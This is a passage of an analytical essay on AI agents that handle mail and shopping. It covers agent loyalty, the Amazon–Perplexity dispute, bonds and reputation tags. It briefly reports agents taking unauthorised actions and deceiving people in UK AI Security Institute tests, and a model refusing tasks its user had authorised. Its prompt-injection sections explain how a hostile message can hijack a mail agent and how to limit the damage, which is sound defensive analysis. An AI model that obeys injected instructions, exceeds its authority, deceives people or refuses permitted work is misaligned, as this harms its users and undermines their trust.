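They make three demands. The first is public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, because a small company that builds an agent on Google's or Meta's model depends on a licence that will probably forbid taking business from the owner. The second is open standards, including credentials that show what an agent can do and who answers for it. Independent clearing houses would check deals between agents for fraud and collusion. The third is that regulators should stop platforms from shutting agents out of the pages that people use, and perhaps require a separate interface for authorised agents.

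Kapoor and colleagues concede that people may prefer platform agents for their convenience, and that platforms have better data and more security experience. They also accept that nobody can yet guarantee an AI system's loyalty, and that a company selling agent advocates has the same profit motive as any other and may change course. They reply that even a partial move towards agent advocates would help. That seems right, but their concessions also mean that a company's promise to be on the user's side proves little. It matters more who pays for the agent, and whether users can take their data elsewhere if the company changes its mind.

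### Agents that platforms lend

Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, divide agents by who provides them. A "bring-your-own" agent comes from outside the platform and carries its user's instructions from site to site. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform, which lends it to customers as a bowling alley lends shoes.

| | Agent the user brings | Agent the platform lends |
|---|---|---|
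| Use on other sites | Yes | Limited |
| Access to the platform's data and tools | Limited, and the platform may slow it down | Full |
| Cost and effort for the user | Setup, subscription, computing power | Very little |
| Fit with the user's interests | Better | The platform may steer the user |
| Changing supplier | Easier | Harder |

Either kind can be a generalist or specialise in one field, such as travel or tax. The specialist that a platform lends probably performs best on that platform, but it offers the most room for steering and is the hardest to inspect.

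Email providers have an advantage over rivals in offering an agent because they already hold the user's messages. Gmail's AI Inbox needs almost no setup, while users have to give a rival's agent access to their account.

A platform that lets users bring their own agents saves computing costs and reduces its liability, but it learns less about its customers and loses the chance to steer them. Shahidi and colleagues also think that, because software costs almost nothing to copy, suppliers may give agents away and earn money from advertising, as search engines do. Such a supplier would depend on advertisers for income, even though its agent is supposed to ignore most of what they send.

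In April 2025, Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 it combined this with Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Stanford HAI points out that customers aren't told how this agent weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. This is a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that Amazon has steered anyone.

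### Can a platform shut out other agents?

Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued, and on 9 March 2026 a court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. The court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had.

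On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), it was a new question whether an AI agent that helps someone use a website is accessing it without authorisation under the federal anti-hacking law.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer. The judges decided that this person was the customer, and that the assistant was a tool. Their decision depended on how Comet, Perplexity's browser, works. It runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

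The decision is narrow, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out. It covers only the federal law and a similar Californian one, and it assesses Amazon's chances of winning without settling the case. Amazon may still be able to rely on its terms of service. A court might also decide differently about an agent with more autonomy, or one whose supplier contacts the website directly. Kapoor and colleagues suggest running agent advocates on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, but the ruling gives more protection to agents on the user's own hardware.

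On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, so Perplexity's Comet could keep shopping on Amazon while the case went back to the lower court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's August opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon has a financial reason to object to outside agents, because they bypass sponsored listings. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at roughly $68.6 billion in 2025.

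Amazon also has arguments that don't depend on advertising. In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that agents must operate openly so that a service provider can monitor them and restrict conduct that endangers customers' private data. In a public statement, it compared agents to food delivery apps, which respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Customer Experience Dive quotes a complaint from Amazon's side that outside agents lack the customer's shopping history and often show wrong prices and delivery dates. Amazon also alleged, in a passage reproduced on the blog Educated Guesswork, that criminals could hijack Comet's assistant and steal customers' data.

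The appeals judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing. Its demand that AI agents identify themselves is harder to dismiss. Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant did not do this, and Kapoor and colleagues also want agents to carry credentials, because "You cannot govern what you cannot identify." But a platform that can recognise outside agents can also block them, so credentials help users only if a rule also guarantees access for their agents. The same dispute could arise over mail, since a user's agent needs access to an account at a company that may offer a competing agent.

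### A legal duty of loyalty

If people use platform agents anyway, the law could require the agents' suppliers to be loyal to users. Stanford HAI proposes requiring both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent to act in the user's best interests within the task, without undisclosed conflicts. It considers this most important in areas such as finance and health care. Disclosing a conflict wouldn't be enough, because users can't see the options the agent passed over.

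In June 2026, US senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which was still a discussion draft in August. Suppliers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which would keep a list of trusted ones. The bill would also prohibit conduct that benefits the agent but harms the user. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the 2024 AI cases that Stanford HAI cites were about exaggerated marketing, not agents with conflicts of interest.

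Pentland, whose Loyal Agents project is run by Stanford with Consumer Reports, has argued that existing law already provides for a duty of loyalty. But *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report the project commissioned, treats the question as unsettled and looks at what companies promise. A survey of the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 found none that expressly accepted duties of loyalty, and paying for a better plan generally made no difference. Even Consumer Reports' user agreement says it creates no fiduciary relationship with users, meaning no legal duty to put their interests first.

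Greenwood proposes writing specific promises into the contract. The supplier could promise to disclose any payment from a seller that influences a recommendation, and that the agent will stay within a spending limit and ask before an important purchase. Suppliers of legal software often accept similar duties, because lawyers need them to keep client information confidential. This suggests that consumer AI companies could do the same if customers demanded it or the law required it.

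To see whether a model would keep these promises, Greenwood wrote 47 scenarios and tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. A language model acting as judge approved its response in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and in all seven business ones. In some of the failures, the model refused to do things its user had authorised. Only three scenarios checked whether it favoured a seller that pays the supplier, and it passed all three. By the formula for clean samples given earlier, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The model had also been told to be loyal, so the test can't show what it would do if its supplier told it to favour a partner.

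Better tests may follow. Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to measure loyalty in simulated environments and is working on a way for users to give an agent limited authority and take it back. Consumer Reports plans prototypes and benchmarks. In *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, it asks whether agents will become "sophisticated sales funnels" and says that Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa were among the companies at the project's second workshop. Attending doesn't oblige these companies to change their terms.

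### How a message can give orders

An agent can be controlled by a stranger even if its supplier is loyal to the user. A language model receives the supplier's instructions, the user's request and the messages to sort as one sequence of text. Markers usually show where each part begins, and the model is trained to treat the parts differently. But training doesn't guarantee that it will, so a sentence in a message can still affect what the model does next, and prompt injection exploits this. An ordinary mail program doesn't have this problem, because it displays the words of a message without acting on their meaning.

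*Guardian Angels* traces the weakness to the flexibility that makes chatbots useful. Anyone may use a chatbot for almost anything, so nearly every request would be legitimate for some user in some situation, and the model has only the text it is given to judge by. Suppliers can train a model to resist a particular attack, but to Gwern, a general solution seems little closer in 2026 than it did in 2021.

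A mail agent is especially exposed because anyone who knows the address can send it text to read. The user doesn't have to open anything or make a mistake. The damage depends on what the agent can do. A hijacked agent that can only rank messages might put a scam at the top of the digest, while one that can also search the mailbox and send replies might forward private messages to the attacker.

Gwern mentions a Meta assistant that could reset passwords and gave hackers access to prominent Instagram accounts when they asked for it. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate powers on behalf of the wrong person. A mail agent is in a similar position, because it has its user's authority and receives a stream of requests from other people. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese authorities cited prompt injection among their reasons for restricting the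 agent OpenClaw in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies.

The sender may be another AI agent rather than a criminal. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people and to carry out prompt injection. The figure comes from an incident in testing, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary use. But it suggests that a mail agent could receive a hostile instruction from another agent whose owner never asked for it.

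Even a low success rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If one hostile message in 1,000 succeeds and attempts are independent, someone who sends ten a day has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. Real attempts aren't independent, because a text that has failed once will often fail again. However, the attacker can change the wording, and as Gwern points out, an attack that has worked can be repeated.

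### What the defences cost

As long as no model reliably ignores hostile text, the safest approach is to limit what a hijacked model can do.

One way to limit the harm from hostile messages is to have the model that reads strangers' messages only fill in a form with the sender, the type of message, any amount of money and any deadline. It can't see other mail or send anything. A separate program, which never sees the original text, then decides what to do. The form must accept only dates, numbers and choices from fixed lists, because free text could carry a hostile instruction into the second program. An attacker could still get the model to enter a false deadline, but couldn't use the model to search the mailbox.

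This separation loses some of a message's meaning. When the landlord offers to send a plumber, "confirm by noon tomorrow" fits the deadline field, but the form has no place for the remark that this is the third request. The separation also gets in the way when a message is supposed to direct the agent. A user may reasonably say, "Do what my accountant asks in today's email." An agent that never acts on a message's text can't do this, and one that does must be sure the accountant really wrote it.

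Narrow permissions keep working after a model has gone wrong. If an agent can write only to addresses its user has written to before, it can't send private letters to a stranger's address, but it can't answer a new client either. If it can see only the last month's mail, a thief gets less, but the agent can't look up an old contract to check whether a deadline is real. Such limits aren't always the default. Stanford HAI notes that Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software, without a built-in way to authorise access. Later versions added one, but developers can still leave it out.

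The agent can also ask its user for approval before it does anything irreversible, such as making a payment. These requests should be rare, because people approve too readily when they get many of them. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should write each request and state the recipient, the amount and the account number, because a hijacked model could describe a payment to a criminal as "rent".

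| Limit on the agent | What an attacker may still achieve | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The model that reads mail can only fill in a form | False details, a better place in the digest | Tone, unusual conditions, help with requests made by email |
| No messages to new addresses | Misleading replies to people the user knows | Replies to new clients and other strangers |
| Access to recent mail only | Theft of recent mail, if the agent has a way to send it | Checks against older messages |
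| The user confirms irreversible acts | An approval from a careless user | Time, and deals that close before the user answers |

These limits barely reduce the agent's usefulness if it only sorts mail. They reduce it much more if the agent also negotiates, because it then has to read the other side's arguments closely, reply to people its user has never met and sometimes agree to terms. This is another reason to split the work among several agents with narrow powers, as one of Gwern's readers suggested.

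### Would a digital twin be harder to turn?

Gwern speculates, without giving test results, that a model trained to be one particular person would resist prompt injection much better than a chatbot. A chatbot asked to email passwords to Russia has no firm reason to refuse, because some user might want that. A model trained as the twin of someone with no connection to Russia would treat the request as absurd. It would read the words in a message as "simply data the persona is looking at", as a person does with an email, and would ask if it was unsure.

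The idea is most plausible for messages that order the agent to do something out of character. But an attacker can also ask for something the user would normally do. A tenant's twin expects to pay rent, so a forged email with new bank details fits its habits. As Gwern writes, people don't believe every phishing email they get. They do believe some, though, and a faithful copy of someone who falls for such emails might fall for them too.

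Because Gwern's twin trains continually on new text, an attacker who wrote to the user often enough might also influence what it learned. The system would need to learn from the user's reactions to a message without treating the message itself as an example of what the user wants. The twin would also still be a language model that reads instructions and messages as one sequence. Personal training might make it less likely to obey a stranger, but it doesn't separate the instructions from the messages.

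Researchers could test the idea by training one copy of a model as a particular person's twin and another as an ordinary assistant. Both would get the same mailbox and the same powers, and attackers could adapt their messages to each. The researchers would also need to count how many legitimate requests each one refused, because a twin that refused every request would look secure. Without such results, a twin should have the same limits as any other agent, especially since Gwern wants to give it far more to do.

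### One flaw, many users

A scammer who wears people down by phone, at half an hour per call, can reach 16 people in an eight-hour day. But if a million people use the same agent, and some text reliably takes control of it, an attacker could send that text to all of them for $100, at the price used earlier of 0.01 cents per copy of a reused text.

People also differ in ways that protect them as a group. One person is suspicious of a message that fools another, and may warn them. Copies of an agent that run on the same model with similar settings are much more likely to make the same mistake on the same day.

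Using many different agents would change this risk but wouldn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance each year of a serious flaw that attackers exploit before anyone fixes it, and that each flaw exposes all its users. The table compares one supplier with a million users to ten suppliers with 100,000 users each and independent flaws.

| Suppliers | Chance of at least one incident in a year | Chance that all million users are exposed | Average number exposed per year |
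|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a 5% risk | 5% | 5% | 50,000 |
| Ten, with a 5% risk each | 40% | Practically zero | 50,000 |
| Ten, with a 10% risk each | 65% | Practically zero | 100,000 |

If suppliers are equally secure, incidents are smaller but more frequent, and the average number of people exposed stays the same. Smaller incidents are still preferable, because banks and support staff can help 100,000 people more easily than a million. But small suppliers may be less secure. Gwern doubts that open-source hobby projects could afford full-time security teams, and the last row shows that a higher risk at each supplier would double the average harm. Ten suppliers that all use the same underlying model might also share its flaws, making them more like a single supplier.

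One advantage of an agent used by many people is that its supplier can fix a flaw for all of them at once, whereas people's own habits are much slower to correct. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone notices the flaw, and Project Deal suggests that users may not notice it themselves.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. If an update made a popular agent treat a bank's fraud alerts as advertising, all the bank's customers who used that agent would stop seeing them at the same time. A supplier could also favour a partner's offers for all its users with a single change.

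### The price of the whole mailbox

A company that holds a million people's mail is worth attacking even if its agent never follows a stranger's instructions. Stanford HAI warns that an agent with access to many kinds of data can work out things its user never disclosed, such as cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status. This information would help anyone who wants to wear that person down. An insurer that knew a claimant was behind on the rent, for example, would know that the claimant couldn't wait long for a settlement.

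Mailboxes contain other people's private information too. A friend who writes about an illness has agreed to share it with the user, but not with the user's software supplier. Even a shopping agent can see a lot. Comet's assistant, for example, sends Perplexity screenshots of whatever page it is working on, including pages in password-protected accounts.

Gwern objects to the third-party doctrine in American law, under which people lose much of their constitutional protection for information they give to a business. He also notes that hackers have used forged legal requests to obtain user data from Apple and Meta.

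Greenwood discusses a 2026 criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*, in which a defendant used Claude on his own initiative to prepare material for his defence. The court held that lawyer-client confidentiality did not protect the material. It left open whether it would have ruled differently if a lawyer had directed the work, and other courts have been more protective of work prepared with AI. It remains unsettled whether mail from a user's lawyer stays protected when an agent reads it, so people in a legal dispute have good reason to keep that mail away from their agent.

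Running the agent at home avoids handing the mail to a company, but relatives or thieves can get at the machine, home internet connections fail, and most people don't want to maintain a server. Gwern therefore expects digital twins to run on dedicated, tamper-proof machines in a data centre, with encrypted connections and a way for users to check what is running. This would be more private than an ordinary cloud service but would cost more.

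Privacy rules may take time to catch up with agents. Stanford HAI compares agents to early smartphones, which left user data largely open to app developers. Apple and Google gave people direct control over what apps could see only after several years, several scandals and intervention by the FTC.

In the meantime, users can give an agent access to less of their mail. The classifier in Lucca's study learned to sort mail using about two hundred labelled emails, so a triage agent doesn't need ten years of correspondence. The user could let it read new messages and keep medical letters, tax records and old mail in a separate account. When the agent needs an old contract to check a deadline, it can ask for that one document.

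## What can be done on the sender's side?

A triage agent starts work only after someone has sent a message, but other measures apply to the sender. Recipients could charge strangers to contact them, and lawmakers can limit how often a company may call. Some of these measures need no AI, while others give an agent better information.

### What a perfect filter throws away

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) compares an error-free filter with an attention bond, money that a stranger must put at risk to reach someone for the first time. After reading the message, the recipient either keeps the bond or returns it. Known contacts don't have to post a bond.

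In their model, a message is worth *s* to the sender and *r* to the recipient, but only if the recipient reads it. Sending costs *cs* whether or not anyone reads the message, and reading costs the recipient *cr*. The two sides together gain

(*s* − *cs*) + (*r* − *cr*).

If anyone can write for free, a sender sends every message for which *s* is greater than *cs*, whatever the values of *r* and *cr*. A perfect filter protects the recipient by blocking every message for which *r* is less than *cr*, but without accounting for *s* and *cs*.

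Suppose an offer is worth 10 cents to the sender and 1 cent to the recipient, who needs 3 cents' worth of time to read it. The filter discards it because the recipient would lose 2 cents. But if the sender paid the recipient 5 cents, the recipient would end up 3 cents ahead and the sender about 5. A filter can't arrange that payment, so neither gets the gain.

The filter also discourages some messages that the recipient would have wanted. Let η be the share of a sender's messages that the filter lets through. The sender pays *cs* for every message but earns *s* only on those that get through, so a message is worth sending only if *s* is greater than *cs*/η. If *cs* is 0.01 cents and η is 1%, *s* must be greater than 1 cent. A club that values each delivered invitation at half a cent will stop sending them, even though a few recipients would have liked to come.

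A threshold of 1 cent is still low enough to make a lot of junk worth sending. A bond raises the threshold to *cs* + *b*, where *b* is the amount the sender expects to lose. If recipients always keep a 5-cent bond, nobody gains by sending a message worth less than about 5 cents. In the earlier example of the $100 sale, where each message seen is worth 1 cent, the campaign breaks even with this filter but loses 4 cents per message with the bond.

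The expected loss *b* is the posted bond multiplied by the chance that the recipient keeps it. If people keep a 5-cent bond from 2% of old friends and 95% of advertisers, the friends lose 0.1 cents on average and the advertisers lose 4.75 cents. A flat tax on every message would charge both groups the same amount. Senders usually know what kind of message they are sending, so with a bond they do some of the sorting themselves.

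However, the bond doesn't always beat a perfect filter. Suppose sending is almost free and a message is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10 cents to its sender, regardless of its value to the recipient. The recipient sets the bond that earns them the most and always keeps it. The table gives the average gain, in cents, for each message someone might send.

| Recipient's value after reading cost | Arrangement | Recipient's gain | Combined gain |
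|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to +2 cents | Free access | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| −6 to +2 cents | Perfect filter | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| −6 to +2 cents | 6-cent bond | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| −18 to +2 cents | Free access | −8.0 | −3.0 |
| −18 to +2 cents | Perfect filter | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| −18 to +2 cents | 9-cent bond | 0.1 | 0.15 |

When messages are only mildly annoying, the bond is better than the filter for the recipient and overall. When they do more harm, the recipient does equally well with either, but the filter produces four times the combined gain. In the milder case, the recipient charges more than is best overall. A 2-cent bond would raise the combined gain to 3.2 cents, but the recipient would get none of it.

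Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may overcharge. Recipients may also misrepresent themselves, for example by posing as keen golfers to collect bonds from golf shops. With current AI, one person could run thousands of these fake identities.

Loder and colleagues suggest that recipients might return a bond because a refund shows real interest and a reputation for refunds attracts senders who couldn't otherwise afford the risk. Deciding what to charge each stranger and when to refund it would be tedious for a person, but a triage agent could do it.

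### What happens when people charge for their inbox

John Levine, who writes about email policy, set out the practical objections in *Attention Bonds* (2008). Once email involves real money, it attracts payment fraud. Criminals could set up fake banks that confirm bonds but never pay them, or trick people into writing to an address that keeps every bond. They could also forge mail from a recipient's friends, who don't have to pay.

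Levine also thought the payments would cost too much to process. PayPal was handling about 500,000 a day, and he estimated that if one email in a hundred involved a bond, there would be about a thousand times as many payments. Banks would have to check the fake bonds too, without earning anything from them.

Some of this is out of date, because mail servers can now verify a sender's domain and a single company can run payments inside its own messaging app without involving other banks. Fraud is still a problem, since someone who hijacks a computer or an account may be able to spend its owner's money on bonds.

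Telegram has built the largest such system among the examples here. Since March 2025, its Premium subscribers have been able to charge people outside their contacts for each message, according to Telegram's *Star Messages, Pinned Gifts, Verification Platform 2.0, and More*. They can exempt particular people and refund a payment with one tap. Telegram sets a maximum price and takes a commission, according to its developer page on paid messages. The charge is closer to a fee than a bond, because the recipient keeps the money unless they decide to return it. Telegram has an advantage over email because it controls the whole channel. Its announcement gives no figures on whether the fee reduces unwanted messages.

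Attempts to charge strangers for sending email are small. Ultra Dune's *I built a pay-to-email service* describes an address that charges strangers one cent per message, so a million messages would cost $10,000. Product Hunt's *VipInbox* (2026) lists a paid inbox that launched in January and has 35 followers and one review. On Product Hunt's *InboxFee* page, the maker of that service said a day after its launch that he thought nobody had paid yet, apart from tests. He expected the fee to "scare away" most strangers and saw that as an advantage.

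That is good enough for someone who doesn't want to hear from strangers. But the bond was supposed to let useful messages from strangers through, and a stranger who has never seen such a request may reasonably take it for a scam. The bond would work better if many people used it, but a small service would struggle to make it common.

Prices also do little to stop attacks with a large payoff. *Inbox Psychology*, by Rythm, a company that sells paid inboxes, calculates that 100,000 messages at four cents each would cost $4,000, more than most mass campaigns can earn back. It concedes that a targeted attacker will pay, and puts the typical damage from a fraud that impersonates a business contact at $125,000. For an attacker who received all of that, a four-cent fee would be worth paying if more than about one in three million messages succeeded.

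Curl's experience suggests another limit of refundable deposits. They might have deterred many of the invented reports in 2025. But by autumn 2026 most reports were accurate, so a fair maintainer would have returned nearly every deposit and still had forty hours of work a day.

### A reputation that senders can lose

Levine preferred reputation systems to payments, and large mail services already use them. Microsoft gives bulk mailers data on their reputation and passes on recipients' complaints. It relaunched the data site in June 2026, although Spam Resource's *SNDS and JMRP in transition* (2026) reports that several people had trouble getting access. These tools are for people who run mail servers and don't help an individual who wants to show a stranger that a message is serious.

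Microsoft Research's *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era* proposes a tag that an individual or a company could attach to an email, a text message or even a phone call. Durak, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Sandi*, worked out the technical design:

1. The sender asks a central server for a tag. It contains a rough version of the sender's reputation score and works for one recipient's address.
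2. The recipient's software checks the tag and shows the score. The recipient doesn't need an account.
3. If the recipient finds the message inappropriate, they can report it by sending the tag back. Each tag allows one report.
4. At the end of a set period, the server adds up the reports and updates the score.

The server doesn't learn who received the message or what it contained. It also adds random noise to the number of reports, which makes it harder for a sender to work out who complained and retaliate. A sender's score recovers over time unless they get too many reports in one period, so an occasional misjudgement does no lasting damage.

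Microsoft Research gives the example of a bank that emails a customer, asking them to check their security settings. The customer would normally ignore such an email as likely phishing, but the tag shows that the sender has a high reputation, so they take a closer look. In another example, a caller claims to be a distant relative and asks about the family. The caller's reputation is only medium, so the recipient hangs up and reports the call.

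The design works only if senders cannot replace a ruined reputation with a new one. Suppose a sender can survive ten reports per period, and 1% of recipients report an advertisement. One account is then enough for 1,000 messages, so a million messages require 1,000 accounts. At $1 per account, that adds only 0.1 cents to the cost of each message. Durak and colleagues leave this problem to other tools, such as identity checks, and assume each sender has only one account or a few.

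Durak and colleagues also accept that the server can't tell a false report from a genuine one, so a company's staff could report every message from a competitor. A high score doesn't make a message true either, because criminals can hijack a well-regarded account. Microsoft Research makes a similar point about the padlock symbol in web browsers, which led people to underestimate risks. It is therefore safer to use the score as additional evidence for a filter than as a reason to trust the message, and Durak and colleagues suggest using it that way.

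### Limits on calls

The US directly limits how persistently debt collectors can call. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a collector is presumed to break the law by calling someone more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or by calling again within a week of speaking to them about it. The Chinese lender's AI called almost twice a day for up to a year, about twice as often as this rule would allow.

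Either side can challenge the presumption. Seven calls spread over a week are normally acceptable, but seven on the same day may still count as harassment. A collector who goes over the limit might have a good excuse, such as calling back after the line dropped during settlement talks.

The limit has gaps. It applies to each debt separately, so a person with three debts could get 21 calls a week. It generally doesn't cover a lender that collects its own loans, as the Chinese lender did. Texts and emails don't count towards the seven calls, although a collector who sends enough of them can still break the general ban on harassment. The gap for texts and emails matters more now that software can write a different text every hour. eCFR's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* shows that the regulation that contains the limit was still part of the federal code in July 2026, but it doesn't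 show how many collectors comply.

An agent could make such a rule easier to enforce by recording every call, noticing the eighth, and drafting a complaint or a request to stop calling. Someone behind on several debts may not have the energy to keep that log themselves.

### Do the do-not-call lists work?

The national Do Not Call list covered more than 258 million phone numbers by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the FTC. Telemarketers must pay for access to the list so they can avoid calling these numbers. Since 1 October 2026, access has cost $85 per area code or $23,425 for the whole country (Rijo, 2026, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*).

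The FTC received 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in that fiscal year, mostly about automated ones. The FTC found that this was about 48% below the roughly five million in 2021. Robocall complaints were also well below their 2017 peak, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). But Gephardt's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* (2026) reports that complaints rose by about 26% nationally in 2025.

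Complaints are a poor measure of calls, since people may give up complaining, or their phones may block calls without their noticing. Complaints also can't isolate the list's effect, because other things changed in the same years. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a total equal to about a dozen calls per person that month. YouMail sells call blocking, and its count includes reminders that people may want.

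The list works best against companies that obey the law. A scammer has little reason to pay $85 to learn which numbers not to call. Based on the congestion model, the list may also lead lawful telemarketers to concentrate on people who haven't joined.

### Can an agent opt out for its user?

Opting out takes the recipient some effort each time, and an agent could do it for them. New American rules may make that harder. Callers have had to honour an opt-out made by any reasonable method. According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, rules due to take effect on 25 November 2026 let callers choose one exclusive method. The method can be a voice or keypad menu during an automated call, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number. The caller must state the method clearly and can then ignore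 requests made in any other way.

An agent can easily reply "stop", but one that reads only texts and email can't press a key during a phone call. The rules let callers treat an opt-out from one category of informational message as covering only that category, so a bank that sends five kinds of notice could require five opt-outs. For marketing, one request still covers all of that caller's advertising. The telecoms regulator, the FCC, was asking for comments on a way to refuse all informational calls at once.

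Since 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required companies that send large volumes of marketing mail to include a standard unsubscribe command that software, such as an AI agent, can carry out. An agent should use it only with senders it recognises, to avoid confirming to scammers that the address is in use.

Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that sends every website the user visits a request not to sell or share their personal data. California treats the signal as a legally valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle charges that included ignoring such signals. From January 2027, browsers must offer Californians a setting of this kind. It could keep a user off some mailing lists and leave senders with fewer personal details to use in their messages, but it doesn't stop anyone from sending them. The Sephora settlement shows that the signal has legal force,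 but it isn't evidence that people who use it receive less junk.

### Fixing the login prompt

Number matching would have addressed the weakness exploited in the Uber attack more directly than an agent could, because a person who isn't trying to log in can't see the number they would have to type. Microsoft has required it for approvals in its Authenticator app since 2023. American cybersecurity officials recommend it, but most companies aren't legally required to use it.

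In the earlier example of fifty prompts, cutting the chance of a mistaken approval from 2% to 0.1% per prompt would lower the chance of at least one mistaken approval from 64% to about 5%. These figures are assumed, but they show why a small change to the prompt can help more than asking people to stay alert.

An attacker can still phone the victim, pretend to be from IT support and read the number out. Passkeys, which tie a login to the user's own device, avoid this by removing the remote prompt. Neither change needs an AI system to judge whether a request is genuine.

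### Restraint by the AI that sends the messages

The companies that make language models can also restrict what their models write to other people. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side, though it doesn't have to represent that side's interests. The constitution also says Claude shouldn't influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise rules out using the company's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

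These rules matter because a duty of loyalty would bind an agent only to its own user, and the person at the other end may be the one who needs protection. That person still gets less protection than the user, because the constitution specifically forbids companies to turn Claude against its own users through false urgency or threats, but covers counterparties only through more general rules about honesty and manipulation.

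A model may also lack the information to detect that it is contributing to harm. If a shop falsely tells it that a sale ends tonight, it can repeat the deadline without any indication that it is false. A model that writes one polite reminder may have no record of the forty others the same company has already sent the recipient. The developer could notice unusual volumes on one customer's account, but this would not reveal a thousand senders who each write one sensible message.

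Senders can also use a different model. Anyone can download a capable one and run it without a supplier who might object, and some campaigns, such as the Chinese lender's scripted calls, don't need one at all. Restraint by the leading developers is therefore much more effective at improving the behaviour of ordinary companies that want a well-known supplier than at stopping criminals.

### Who gets shut out

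A price screens senders by what they can afford as well as by how much they expect to gain. A debt collector would hardly notice a two-dollar bond, but Levine pointed out that it could be a large part of a week's spending money for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account to pay it from.

Identity checks exclude other people. A whistleblower may have good reason to hide their name from a journalist, and many people keep their work separate from other parts of their lives. Microsoft Research thinks cryptography can keep a person's identities separate while still linking each sender to a real person. That would help people who have accepted documents but want privacy, though people without such documents would still be excluded.

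Making these measures optional reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 1,000 strangers each send a message, and 20 of the messages are wanted. Half of the people who sent those 20 attach a bond, but only 1% of the others do. About 50% of the messages with a bond are then wanted, while the wanted share of the rest falls from 2% to about 1%. A good agent will therefore rank a stranger who can't pay lower than before, even though the message is the same.

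An agent should therefore accept several kinds of evidence, such as a bond, a reputation tag or an introduction from someone the user knows. It should also read messages that have none of these. Reading them takes the agent almost no effort, so the user has less reason than in 2006 to require senders to pay before letting their messages in.

### What is left for the agent

Number matching and limits on calls can replace an agent for the problems they cover, because they don't depend on anyone judging a message. Do-not-call lists do the same for lawful telemarketing. All three measures also protect people who would never set up an agent, as long as they apply by default.

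Bonds, reputation scores and email opt-outs mostly make the agent's work easier, and the effect could be large. Suppose these measures stopped 90% of the unwanted mail in the earlier example of a day with 980 unwanted and 20 wanted messages. The agent could then use a much looser threshold and still deliver only about 20 of the remaining 98 unwanted messages. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would deliver 99.8% of wanted messages instead of 95%, missing about one every 24 days instead of one a day.

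These measures help much less against a counterparty with a lot at stake in a single case. An insurer can afford any reasonable bond, has a verified identity and needs only one polite email to offer $6,000 for a claim worth more. A legal deadline for paying valid claims would help the claimant more than charging the insurer to send emails.
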